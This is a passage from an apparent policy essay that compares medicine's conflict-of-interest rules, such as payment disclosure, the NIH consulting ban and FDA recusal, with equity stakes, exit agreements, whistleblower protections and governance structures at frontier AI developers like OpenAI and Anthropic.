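All of these experiments used small sums and participants whose careers were not at risk, whereas a doctor who exaggerates may lose patients or a licence. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory studies of disclosure have produced conflicting results, and that some researchers expect feedback, sanctions and professional norms to reduce the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that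 the adviser is lying on purpose. Most experts with conflicts of interest believe what they say, which makes it much harder to know how far to discount their advice.

### What disclosure does to the person receiving it

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person it is meant to protect. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) describes an experiment with 240 members of the public at a truck parked in Pittsburgh. An adviser, who was a stranger, recommended one of two dice to each chooser, who then picked one to roll for a prize. Die A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people with no adviser preferred it. But some advisers could roll for a prize of their own only if the chooser picked die B.

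When these advisers kept quiet about their interest, 42% of the choosers picked die B, compared with 76% when the advisers had to disclose it. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, as it should, but it also made them uncomfortable about turning it down. The adviser was watching them choose, and "I get nothing if you choose die A" sounds like a request for a favour as well as a warning.

The prizes were mostly chocolate bars and $5 gift cards, so people gave up little by being kind to a stranger. A patient choosing an operation has much more reason to resist the pressure. But patients also depend on their doctors and may see them again for years, so some of the pressure probably remains.

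Sah and colleagues found that people felt less pressure when a third party told them about the conflict, when they could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. These changes are easy to make, and their effect suggests that much of the problem comes from how people disclose. Sah (2023) warns in *The paradox of disclosure* that disclosure can also make an adviser more persuasive by signalling expertise. When a doctor mentions a consulting contract with a drug company, a patient may take it as a sign that the doctor is an expert.

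### How doctors read trials that companies fund

Doctors reading a medical journal face no such social pressure, and they know more than most patients about judging a study. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, showed doctors summaries of drug trials. The summaries varied in the trial's rigor and in what they disclosed about its funding.

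The doctors gave more weight to the rigorous trials. But at every level of quality, they were less willing to believe a trial, or to act on it, if a drug company had funded it. They also judged the methods of company-funded trials to be less rigorous. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to NEJM Clinician.

Jeffrey Drazen, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine*, responded with an editorial called "Believe the Data". His worry was reasonable, because doctors who distrust a good trial may not prescribe a drug that would help their patients. But some distrust of well-run trials also makes sense, because the Cochrane review found that company-funded studies can pass most quality checks and still favour the company.

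Readers can't tell from a disclosure how much to discount a result. For example, company funding might inflate the reported benefit of one drug by 30% and have no effect on the result for another company's drug. Both papers would carry the same sentence about funding, and a reader who discounted both results by 15% would discount the first too little and the second too much.

Doctors may also pay less attention to funding than Kesselheim's results suggest. A later randomised trial among general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that such statements had a large effect on the doctors' confidence in a study's conclusions.

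### Prescribing after payments became public

Disclosure laws may also work by making doctors behave differently when they know people can look up their payments. In 2009, Massachusetts began requiring drug companies to report their payments to doctors. In *Let the Sunshine In*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) used six years of claims from a large health insurer to compare doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the border in four neighbouring states.

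Prescriptions for branded drugs fell in Massachusetts compared with its neighbours, by 46–54% for statins, 50–56% for antidepressants and 31–32% for antipsychotics, according to Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020). Generic prescriptions also fell, though by less. Makers of generics seldom pay doctors, so Guo and colleagues suspected that doctors had started watching their own habits and prescribing less of everything.

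Chao and Larkin (2022) studied the same law in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* and found a much smaller effect. They tracked prescriptions for 254 drugs written by more than 2,700 doctors at academic medical centres in Massachusetts and nearly 2,600 in other states. Prescriptions for promoted drugs fell by about 4%, or 135,000 over two years, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*.

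The large gap between 4% and 50% may be partly because the two teams studied different doctors and drugs, and because many academic centres had already restricted contact with sales staff, which would leave less for a state law to change. Even so, it is hard to believe that publicity alone halved the use of statins. Massachusetts also banned many gifts and restricted meals under the same law, so neither figure measures the effect of disclosure by itself. The 4% figure is probably a safer guide for other places, because it covers many more kinds of drug.

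The doctors who took the most money did not significantly change their prescribing. Almost all of the decline came from doctors who had accepted little or nothing. Chao and Larkin concluded that outright bans might be necessary for those who took the most. They also found that the law had less effect on the prescribing of drugs less than a year old. If sales visits were valuable mainly because they informed doctors about new drugs, fewer visits should have affected those drugs most.

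Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues reported in 2012 that earlier disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia had little effect on prescribing. Nobody knows whether patients in Massachusetts benefited from the fall in prescribing there. Some may have avoided a drug they didn't need, and others may have gone without a statin that would have prevented a heart attack.

Congress extended disclosure to the whole country with the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010. Companies started recording their payments in August 2013, and the public could search them from September 2014. Ten years after the reporting started, its effects remained uncertain, according to *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*. Drug companies still paid doctors $3.6 billion in 2019, according to Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021) in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*.

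### Restrictions on sales visits

Some hospitals went further than disclosure and kept drug companies' sales staff away from their doctors. The best evidence on whether this worked is *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017). It compared doctors at 19 academic medical centres that restricted sales visits between 2006 and 2012 with similar doctors elsewhere.

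Promoted drugs had about 19.3% of the market at the centres before the restrictions. Their share then fell by 1.67 percentage points, or nearly 9%, relative to the other doctors. The change was modest on average, but it varied a lot with the centre's policy. Eleven of the 19 centres limited gifts, restricted where sales staff could go, and set out how they would enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those 11, but at only one of the eight centres whose policies lacked at least one of these parts.

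The comparison doesn't prove that enforcement made the difference, because centres that enforce their rules may also have doctors who are more sceptical of drug companies. But the pattern is fairly consistent, and the simple explanation is that doctors keep meeting sales staff much as before when the staff can ignore a rule without consequences.

These restrictions have some of the best evidence behind them, but they are also among the least popular. *A new survey to evaluate conflict of interest policies* asked staff at academic medical centres about several kinds of rule. Restrictions on sales staff satisfied the fewest respondents, 70%, compared with some 85% for policies on financial disclosure. This may be because only the restrictions changed respondents' working day.

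### The ban at the National Institutes of Health

The NIH, which employs thousands of scientists as well as funding research elsewhere, tried the strictest rules. After newspapers and congressional hearings exposed its scientists' dealings with industry, the agency announced in February 2005 that none of its employees could consult for drug, biotechnology or medical device companies. Agres reported in *NIH bans all consulting* that the ban also covered consulting for universities, hospitals and research institutes that received NIH money. The agency also set new limits on owning shares in affected companies for all employees, their spouses and their young children.

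NIH employees protested the rules. The government received more than 1,400 comments, about 1,200 from NIH staff and another 70 or so from their families, according to the final version of the rules, *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct and Financial Disclosure Requirements* (2005), issued by the US health department (HHS), which includes the NIH. Many people asked why the share limits should apply to staff who had no influence over anything that affected a company. A group of NIH scientists proposed sorting employees into about five categories by their duties, with stricter rules for those whose work carried more risk.

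The department rejected that scheme but accepted part of the reasoning. From August, it limited only senior employees and their immediate families, to $15,000 in an affected company or $50,000 in funds that specialise in the industry. Most scientists could own any shares they liked, but nobody could consult for the industry, as Agres noted in *NIH eases ethics rules*. The softer version was arguably better designed than the original, because a technician with $20,000 of drug company shares can do far less harm than a director who decides which trials to run.

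Researchers surveyed 900 of the agency's scientists about three years later, and 70% replied. The share who consulted for industry had fallen from 33.1% to 7.8%, and the share with any industry relationship from 51.8% to 33.2%. The scientists published almost as many articles as before, 5.26 a year compared with 5.29.

The scientists still disliked the rules. About 80% thought the rules were too restrictive and 77% thought they made it harder for the agency to do its job, while 45% thought they had improved public trust. These answers support Thomas Stossel's complaint that the ban damaged morale. They are weaker evidence that it damaged science, although counting articles would miss a discovery that never reached patients because its inventor couldn't advise a company. The survey also left out anyone who had quit because of the rules or turned down a job at the agency.

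The ban clearly reduced financial ties, which was its immediate purpose. Nobody compared the scientists' decisions before and after the ban, so it is unknown whether their judgement improved.

### A journal that banned conflicted authors

In 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* banned editorials and review articles by authors with conflicts of interest. Kassirer, its editor for most of that decade, recalled that the journal lost no expertise as a result. But in 2000 the journal admitted that 19 of 40 recent reviews of drug treatments had broken the rule. Their authors had links to relevant companies, which the editors had failed to notice or act on.

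In 2002 Drazen and Gregory Curfman relaxed the ban so that it applied only to "significant" financial interests. An author could then take up to $10,000 a year from a relevant company. They explained that in two years the journal had been able to commission and publish only one review of a new kind of drug treatment, because so many of the people who knew about new drugs had worked with the companies that made them.

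Their difficulty is good evidence that few experts without ties were available for new drugs, where companies control most of the early knowledge. It is weaker evidence for older drugs, which many independent researchers have studied. The 19 reviews also cast doubt on Kassirer's memory of the policy. If editors who believed they were enforcing a ban published authors with conflicts of interest almost half the time in one series, they can't have been finding independent experts as easily as they thought.

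The change made it possible to test whether the ban had mattered. Someone could take the reviews from the five years before and after 2002, hide the authors' names, and ask independent doctors to rate how favourably each treated its drug compared with the evidence available at the time.

### Recusal and waivers at the FDA

The FDA's advisory committees rely mainly on recusal, with waivers for experts the agency thinks it can't do without. In practice, the agency for a long time usually granted waivers to experts with conflicts. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting expert declared a conflict. Committee members recused themselves only 22 times, or in about 1% of all appearances.

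The FDA automatically excluded people from a meeting if they had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in a company that the meeting could affect. Below those limits, it could decide case by case.

Lurie and colleagues then examined how the votes would have gone without the experts who had conflicts, which they could do for 76 meetings about particular drugs. The margin would have become less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but the result would not have changed at any of the 76.

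This may be better evidence about how committee votes add up than about bias. Suppose a panel has 13 voting experts, and the four with conflicts all support the drug. Removing them turns a 10 to 3 vote for the drug into 6 to 3, which still passes, but turns a 7 to 6 vote into 3 to 6, which fails. Recusal therefore changes the outcome only when the vote is close, and many of the votes were unanimous.

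In 2005, a panel advising the FDA voted on whether Vioxx and two similar painkillers should be on the market. Experts who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, while those without conflicts cast 56% of theirs. Without the conflicted experts, the panel would have recommended against two of the three. The FDA did not have to follow the advice, and soon asked Pfizer to withdraw one of the drugs, Bextra, despite the panel's support for it.

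Experts with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely than others to support a drug, even though its success might hurt the company that had paid them. Too few experts had ties to the drug's own maker to show much either way. The FDA argued that the votes cleared the experts, who seemed to vote against their own financial interests. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), a study done for the agency, extended the data to early 2008 and found no evidence that having a financial interest made experts more likely to vote in its favour.

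Another possibility is that experts who work with industry become more sympathetic to new drugs in general. Comparing each expert's votes with their own company's interests would not detect that bias. Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), which covered 379 meetings, did find a bias among experts with ties only to the drug's maker. The earlier studies probably had too few such experts to detect it.

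Congress tightened the rules in 2007. Experts could not take part in an FDA committee if its work could affect their finances, unless the FDA granted a waiver because it needed their expertise, and the law capped the number of waivers. By 2012 the cap was 11.5% of members, according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA User Fee Acts* (2012). Congress then loosened the cap after complaints that empty committee seats might slow drug approvals. More recently, the GAO reported that the FDA had not shared how it decides on some conflicts of interest and on cases that might only look like conflicts.

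### Whether people followed the rules

Medicine has many examples of rules that failed because people didn't follow them. Lexchin describes interviews with clinical researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, in which fewer than half could describe their university's policy on conflicts of interest. The institutions' practices also often differed from their policies.

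Inspectors from the US health department reviewed how universities and other institutions handled conflicts of interest in NIH-funded research. They reported in 2009 that 90% of the institutions let researchers alone decide which of their financial interests were relevant enough to report. A researcher who sincerely believed that $50,000 in shares had no effect on the work could therefore leave them out without the university knowing.

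The US Public Health Service closed this gap in 2011 by requiring researchers to tell their institution about all significant financial interests related to their professional duties. The institution then had to decide which ones created a conflict. The threshold for reporting fell from $10,000 to $5,000, and any shares in a private company counted. Institutions also had to make conflicts public, on a website or on request. In 2019 inspectors found that the NIH had made progress in reviewing the reports it received, but recommended regular checks on their quality. The system still depends on researchers to report honestly.

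People may also do only what a rule requires. In 2002 the FDA told its advisers to disclose the value of their interests and whether these involved the drug's maker or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that nearly everyone complied. But the FDA did not ask for the competitor's name, and the share of competitor disclosures that included the name fell from 54% to 1%.

The largest gap in the FDA's rules is that advisers don't have to report what a company may offer them later. They must report only what they own, what they have recently earned and what they are negotiating. In *Hidden Conflicts?*, an investigation for the journal *Science*, Piller (2018) looked up payments that 107 doctors received after advising on 28 drugs. Most received money or research funding from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Forty received more than $10,000, and seven received more than $1 million.

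Companies and the FDA want the same experts, so many of these doctors would probably have received the money however they voted. The payments therefore don't show that anyone sold a vote. To test whether companies rewarded votes, someone would need to compare doctors who supported a company's drug with equally eminent doctors who opposed it, and see whether the company later paid the supporters more. But even if no one makes an offer, an adviser who has seen older colleagues receive such payments can guess that companies pay friendly experts well.

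### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers could copy any of these rules, but medicine tried them under conditions that seldom hold in AI.

| Rule in medicine | What changed | Main difference at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure of payments | Prescribing fell, but not among the doctors who took the most | Nearly everyone has a large stake |
| Restrictions on sales visits | A small shift away from promoted drugs, mostly where centres enforced the rules | The company selling the product is also the employer |
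| NIH ban on consulting and limits on shares | Consulting fell by three quarters and publishing held steady | Salary comes from the company too |
| Ban on conflicted authors | The journal missed many ties, then relaxed the rule | Fewer experts work independently |
| Recusal from FDA votes | Rare, and seldom decisive | Few colleagues without shares can take over |

The most obvious difference is that the stakes in AI are much larger. The NIH limited senior officials to $15,000 in one company, and the FDA automatically excluded advisers with more than $100,000. A junior safety researcher with $2 million in Anthropic shares has 20 times the FDA's limit and more than 130 times the NIH's. The doctors in Massachusetts who ignored disclosure were those who took the most from drug companies, and by that standard almost everyone at a frontier developer receives a lot. If the same pattern holds, publishing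 what safety staff own would mainly affect those who own the least.

Large holdings are at least much easier to track than thousands of free lunches. A developer knows how many shares it has given each employee and when they vest, so it could check a safety researcher's holdings in its own shares without asking the researcher. That would avoid the weakness that the inspectors found in universities. The developer would still have to rely on researchers to report shares in rival companies honestly.

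Medicine's rules also relied on experts having another source of income. An NIH scientist who gave up consulting still had a government salary, and a doctor who stopped accepting lunches from sales staff was still paid by the hospital. Safety staff have no such income, so the closest equivalent to the NIH's rule would be to give the final judgement to someone employed elsewhere.

The problem of future rewards is worse in AI than in medicine because only a few companies build frontier models. A heart specialist who annoys one drug company can consult for a dozen others or simply treat patients. A specialist in testing frontier models for dangerous abilities has perhaps five or six obvious employers in industry, and some of those employers' staff know one another well. An outside evaluator who hopes to join a developer in two years may hesitate to write a harsh report now. Barring evaluators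 from working for a company for two years after judging its models would deal with this, but it would also make the job less attractive to the people who are good at it.

The FDA could tolerate some conflicts on its committees because their votes weren't final. When the panel supported Bextra, the FDA, which had its own scientists, overruled it. No US agency has to approve a frontier model before it goes on sale, so when employees with shares recommend a release and executives with more shares agree, the model is released. Recusal was also easier at the FDA, where voting experts had a conflict in only about 28% of their appearances and the members without conflicts could usually decide the vote.

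Independent replication also protects medicine, though more slowly. If a company's trial exaggerates a drug's benefits, other researchers can run their own trials, and doctors can compare the drug with older ones over years of use. This can take far too long, as it did with Vioxx, but it usually exposes the error. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but a newer model may replace it before they finish, and they usually can't repeat the developer's tests on versions used only internally. An official who distrusts a company's safety report may therefore have no independent one to consult.

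For the same reason, the findings on how people respond to disclosure are probably more useful for AI than the findings on prescribing. Suppose a safety researcher tells a minister in person that a model is safe, and mentions owning $2 million of the developer's shares. The minister may trust the advice less but still find it awkward to reject, and the researcher may feel that disclosing the shares has dealt with the conflict of interest. The experiments suggest it would be better for the government's own staff to collect the information about shares and give it to the minister separately, and for the minister to decide after the researcher has left.

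The NIH's second attempt also gives developers a precedent for restricting the shares of staff who sign off releases without restricting most other employees. Developers would need to time such a rule carefully, because staff can't comply with an order to sell while they are barred from selling. IDA, a US research institute, found through interviews that government science jobs have this problem, because recruits from industry may be unable to give up stock options that a start-up controls. Anthropic's lock-up creates the same obstacle for now.

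## How vesting, exit agreements and board rules work inside the companies

Researchers who correctly judge that a model is dangerous may still keep quiet for fear of losing their shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff choose between keeping their equity and being free to criticise the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. OpenAI asked him, like other leavers, to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who signed couldn't tell anyone they had made the promise. Kelsey Piper revealed these terms that May in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024).

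Companies often offer extra severance pay in return for such a promise. OpenAI instead threatened equity that people had already earned:

1. Employees received units that entitled them to part of OpenAI's future profits and vested over several years.
2. When they left, OpenAI sent them the agreement, in some cases with only seven days to sign it.
3. If they refused, or signed and later criticised the company, they could lose all their units, including vested ones.
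4. Even if they kept the units, OpenAI could exclude them from the sales it arranged for staff, which were almost the only way to turn units into cash.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told the *New York Times* that his vested units were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth.

The day after Piper's article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision that allowed it and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that Altman had signed and that gave OpenAI this power. He may have signed them without reading closely, in which case he didn't know how OpenAI was silencing its critics.

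Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

The threat of losing units can pressure departing employees to sign even if, as OpenAI says in its defence, it never took anyone's. If someone leaving with $1.7 million in units thinks there is a 20% chance of losing them, refusing to sign has an expected cost of $340,000. Many people would sign because they had nothing critical to say at the time, and would feel the restriction only when they changed their minds. Because the clause was secret, outsiders could also mistake a former employee's silence for approval.

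Anthropic had used such clauses too, though less widely. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some severance agreements had included them, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The right to warn and the law

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

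- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and stop punishing critics through their vested equity
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

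The letter's main argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of AI's dangers involve nothing illegal. For example, a company could legally train a model that its own staff considered reckless.

The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide when the other channels have failed. A mistaken employee could publish details that help an attacker. But without this commitment, a company that ignores every internal warning can keep those warnings from the public.

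California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could contribute to more than 50 deaths. It also protects them if they report that a developer has broken the act. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give each person who reports through it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

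This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most of the people Adam Scholl wanted companies to pay in cash, but probably not a pretraining engineer who notices a danger first. It also doesn't cover going to the press. Kokotajlo would have gained little from it in 2024, because he had lost confidence in the company generally and wanted to be able to say so publicly.

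Federal law has no whistleblower protection written specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of a substantial danger to public safety even if nobody had broken a law. It would also bar companies from using contracts to make people waive these rights.

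Anthropic's listing gave its staff a further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that it tests every model for a certain danger, and a researcher discovered that it had skipped the test, the researcher could report this under the act as a possible deception of investors. If the company ran the test, disclosed the result and released the model anyway, the act would not protect a researcher who reported the danger, however serious it was.

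### Vesting dates and limits on selling

Vesting can pressure employees to delay resigning even when no clause restricts what they say. Suppose a researcher receives $250,000 of shares every quarter and decides on 20 January that the company's next release is reckless. The next shares vest on 15 February. Resigning immediately would forfeit them. The researcher could keep them by waiting 26 days, but the company may release the model in the meantime. After that, the researcher may have the same reason to wait for the shares that vest in May.

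The first vesting date matters most for new recruits, who have no vested shares until they reach it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his. OpenAI used to make new staff wait a year, cut this to six months in 2025 and abolished the wait that December, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. The company wanted recruits to take risks at work without worrying that a dismissal would cost them their first shares. The change also reduces how much money they risk losing if they object to a release.

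Once a company lists its shares, its staff also have to follow insider trading law. Nobody may trade on important information that the company hasn't made public, and most listed companies bar staff from trading for several weeks around each set of results. These rules can stop the people who judge risk from selling their shares. For example, a safety researcher might plan to sell $1 million of shares on 19 January to end a conflict of interest, but learn from tests a week earlier that the company must delay its most important model by six months. The researcher would then have to keep the shares until the company announced the delay, and would lose $100,000 if the price then fell by 10%. Many listed companies also ban staff from offsetting their stake by betting against the company's shares.

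The usual solution is a trading plan, under which an employee tells a broker in advance when to sell and doesn't intervene afterwards. US rules require ordinary employees to wait at least 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale. A developer could ask everyone who assesses risk to adopt a plan that sells their shares as soon as they vest. They would still have a stake in their unvested shares, but vested ones wouldn't accumulate, and no test result could interfere with the sales.

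Anthropic's shares had no daily price when Coxon resigned in September. Now that the company is listed, a post like Coxon's could move the share price within minutes, and its author could face questions about who had traded beforehand. General statements about extinction, like Evan Hubinger's, carry little legal risk because they don't disclose the company's unannounced plans. Saying that the next model failed a particular test is much riskier, but also more useful to the public. Lawyers who tell staff to be careful may therefore leave them free to give only the vaguest warnings.

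The lock-up also gives employees a reason to delay public criticism. Those who want to denounce Anthropic and still get a good price for their shares would do better to sell first, and most staff can't sell most of their holdings until spring 2027. If several critics speak up soon after that, they may have changed their minds earlier.

### OpenAI's rule for directors

OpenAI once had a much stricter rule on financial stakes for its directors than for its staff. In 2019 it created a commercial arm, controlled by its nonprofit board, to raise money from investors. Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes in the new business at any one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including decisions about payments to investors and employees.

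This combined recusal with a limit on holdings, so enough directors without a stake could always vote when the others stood aside.

The rule was tested hardest in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff "who held valuable equity in the company", as Time put it in May 2024. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

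The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. Many employees were also loyal to him or angry that the board had explained so little. The episode still shows the limits of a rule that covers only directors. The board could ignore the share price, but it couldn't run the company without its staff, who stood to lose a great deal of money if OpenAI collapsed.

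A restructuring in October 2025 replaced this arrangement. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and appoints and removes all of the corporation's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Under the settlement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions.

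The settlement does not appear to include a limit on directors' shareholdings like the one from 2019. Telling directors to disregard money is a poor substitute, because Don Moore's experiments suggest that people badly underestimate how much money influences them.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026, are partly insulated from this influence because they sit only on the foundation's board. Christiano also attends the company's board without a vote.

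But the foundation itself owns 26% of OpenAI, worth about $222 billion at the $852 billion valuation the company used for its 2026 share buyback. If halting a release lowered that value by a tenth, the foundation would have $22 billion less to spend on its causes. Kolter could therefore face the same dilemma as an Anthropic employee who has pledged everything to charity, even if he owns no shares.

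### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who are not supposed to have any financial interest in the company. According to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, the trust holds a special class of shares that pay nothing and mainly give it the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. It has no vote on other matters that go to shareholders.

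Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company's board chose the first five, and the trustees now consult Anthropic before appointing anyone. A fixed fee would not give trustees a stake in the share price, but because their terms are so short, a generous fee could make them reluctant to annoy the fellow trustees who decide whether they stay.

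In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank, the economist Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. But a ban on shares does little good if trustees can expect to move into jobs that pay in shares. Anthropic could prevent this by making trustees wait two years before taking such jobs.

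It is less clear how far the trust can block the company's actions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes it as able to block major decisions. Anthropic mentions only a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example and assumes the trust would have to act through the directors it chose.

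The trust has sometimes lacked even the board majority it is entitled to. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so for about five months the founders' side could have won any vote that split the board evenly. The trust could have ended this by filling the seat.

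The directors whom the trust appoints may own shares themselves. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that these directors also owe legal duties to shareholders, which he gave as a reason why Anthropic's board couldn't do what OpenAI's had done. Israel was trying to reassure investors and customers, but those duties are much less reassuring to anyone who hoped the trust would put safety first in a crisis.

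Directors of a public benefit corporation can put safety first but don't have to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter to illustrate the advantage in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he would run it badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. But Israel told Time that the structure is "a flexibility, not a mandate" and that he knew of no way for the public to sue if Anthropic's directors neglected its mission.

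The founders have more lasting power than the trustees. A special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety. Christiano, whose career was in AI safety, was one of the first five trustees but resigned in 2024.

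The rules for overriding the trust have changed too. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the trust gained control of more board seats. A simple majority can now dissolve the trust, but only if all seven co-founders agree. Speaking to NPR, Roberto Tallarita imagined founders and employees overriding the trust this way.

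### Who decides on a release

These arrangements matter largely because the people without shares don't make the decisions about models. According to Stokel-Walker, a group of OpenAI staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive or someone he names decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The safety committee can step in afterwards.

Anthropic's prospectus is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. Under the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the final decision belonged to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the "responsible scaling officer", a post Jared Kaplan took up that month. Both are co-founders. The board does have a safety and risk committee, which in October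 consisted of two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

| Who | Part in a release | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | Choose four of the seven directors | No shares |
| Anthropic's directors | Oversee the executives | Some own shares |
| Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan | Had the final say under the 2024 policy | More than $20 billion each |
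| OpenAI's safety committee | Can halt a release | Its foundation owns 26% of the company |
| Sam Altman | Decides, or names someone who does | No direct equity after the 2025 restructuring |

Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, which is unusual for a chief executive. The restructuring two years later didn't give him any, though he has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI. If shares were the main reason executives take risks, OpenAI should have been more careful than Anthropic in those years. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024, evidently didn't think it was. Time reported his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is only one comparison, and the companies differ in many other ways, but it fits Drake Thomas's view that other pressures can matter more than equity.

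At Anthropic, the ban on shares applies to the trustees, who don't decide on releases themselves. They choose directors, who oversee the executives who make those decisions. Anthropic has written that it doesn't expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. The trustees could replace directors who repeatedly let dangerous models through, but that is slow when a release may be two weeks away. OpenAI's safety committee is much closer to the decision and can act on a single model. It is the better design for that purpose, although its members have weaker protection from financial interests than Anthropic's trustees do.

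Neither arrangement covers the staff who run the tests and write the reports. Nasdaq requires the companies it lists, including Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, to publish a code of conduct that covers conflicts of interest. But companies write these codes mainly to protect themselves. A typical code would bar an engineer from secretly owning part of a supplier or working evenings for a rival. It would treat shares in the employer as a sign of loyalty, since companies grant them so that staff will care about the share price.

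No frontier developer appears to publish a rule that limits how much equity its safety staff can hold, requires disclosure of their holdings, or keeps the largest shareholders out of release decisions. Employees who write Anthropic's safety claims can own millions of dollars of its shares, yet the company holds them to a looser standard than the outside reviewers of those claims.

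## Who pays the outside evaluators

Outside evaluators who own no shares in a developer still need salaries, computing power and access to models that only the developer can grant. METR and Apollo Research are two of the best-known evaluators of frontier models. METR takes no money from AI companies, while Apollo asks them to pay the market rate.

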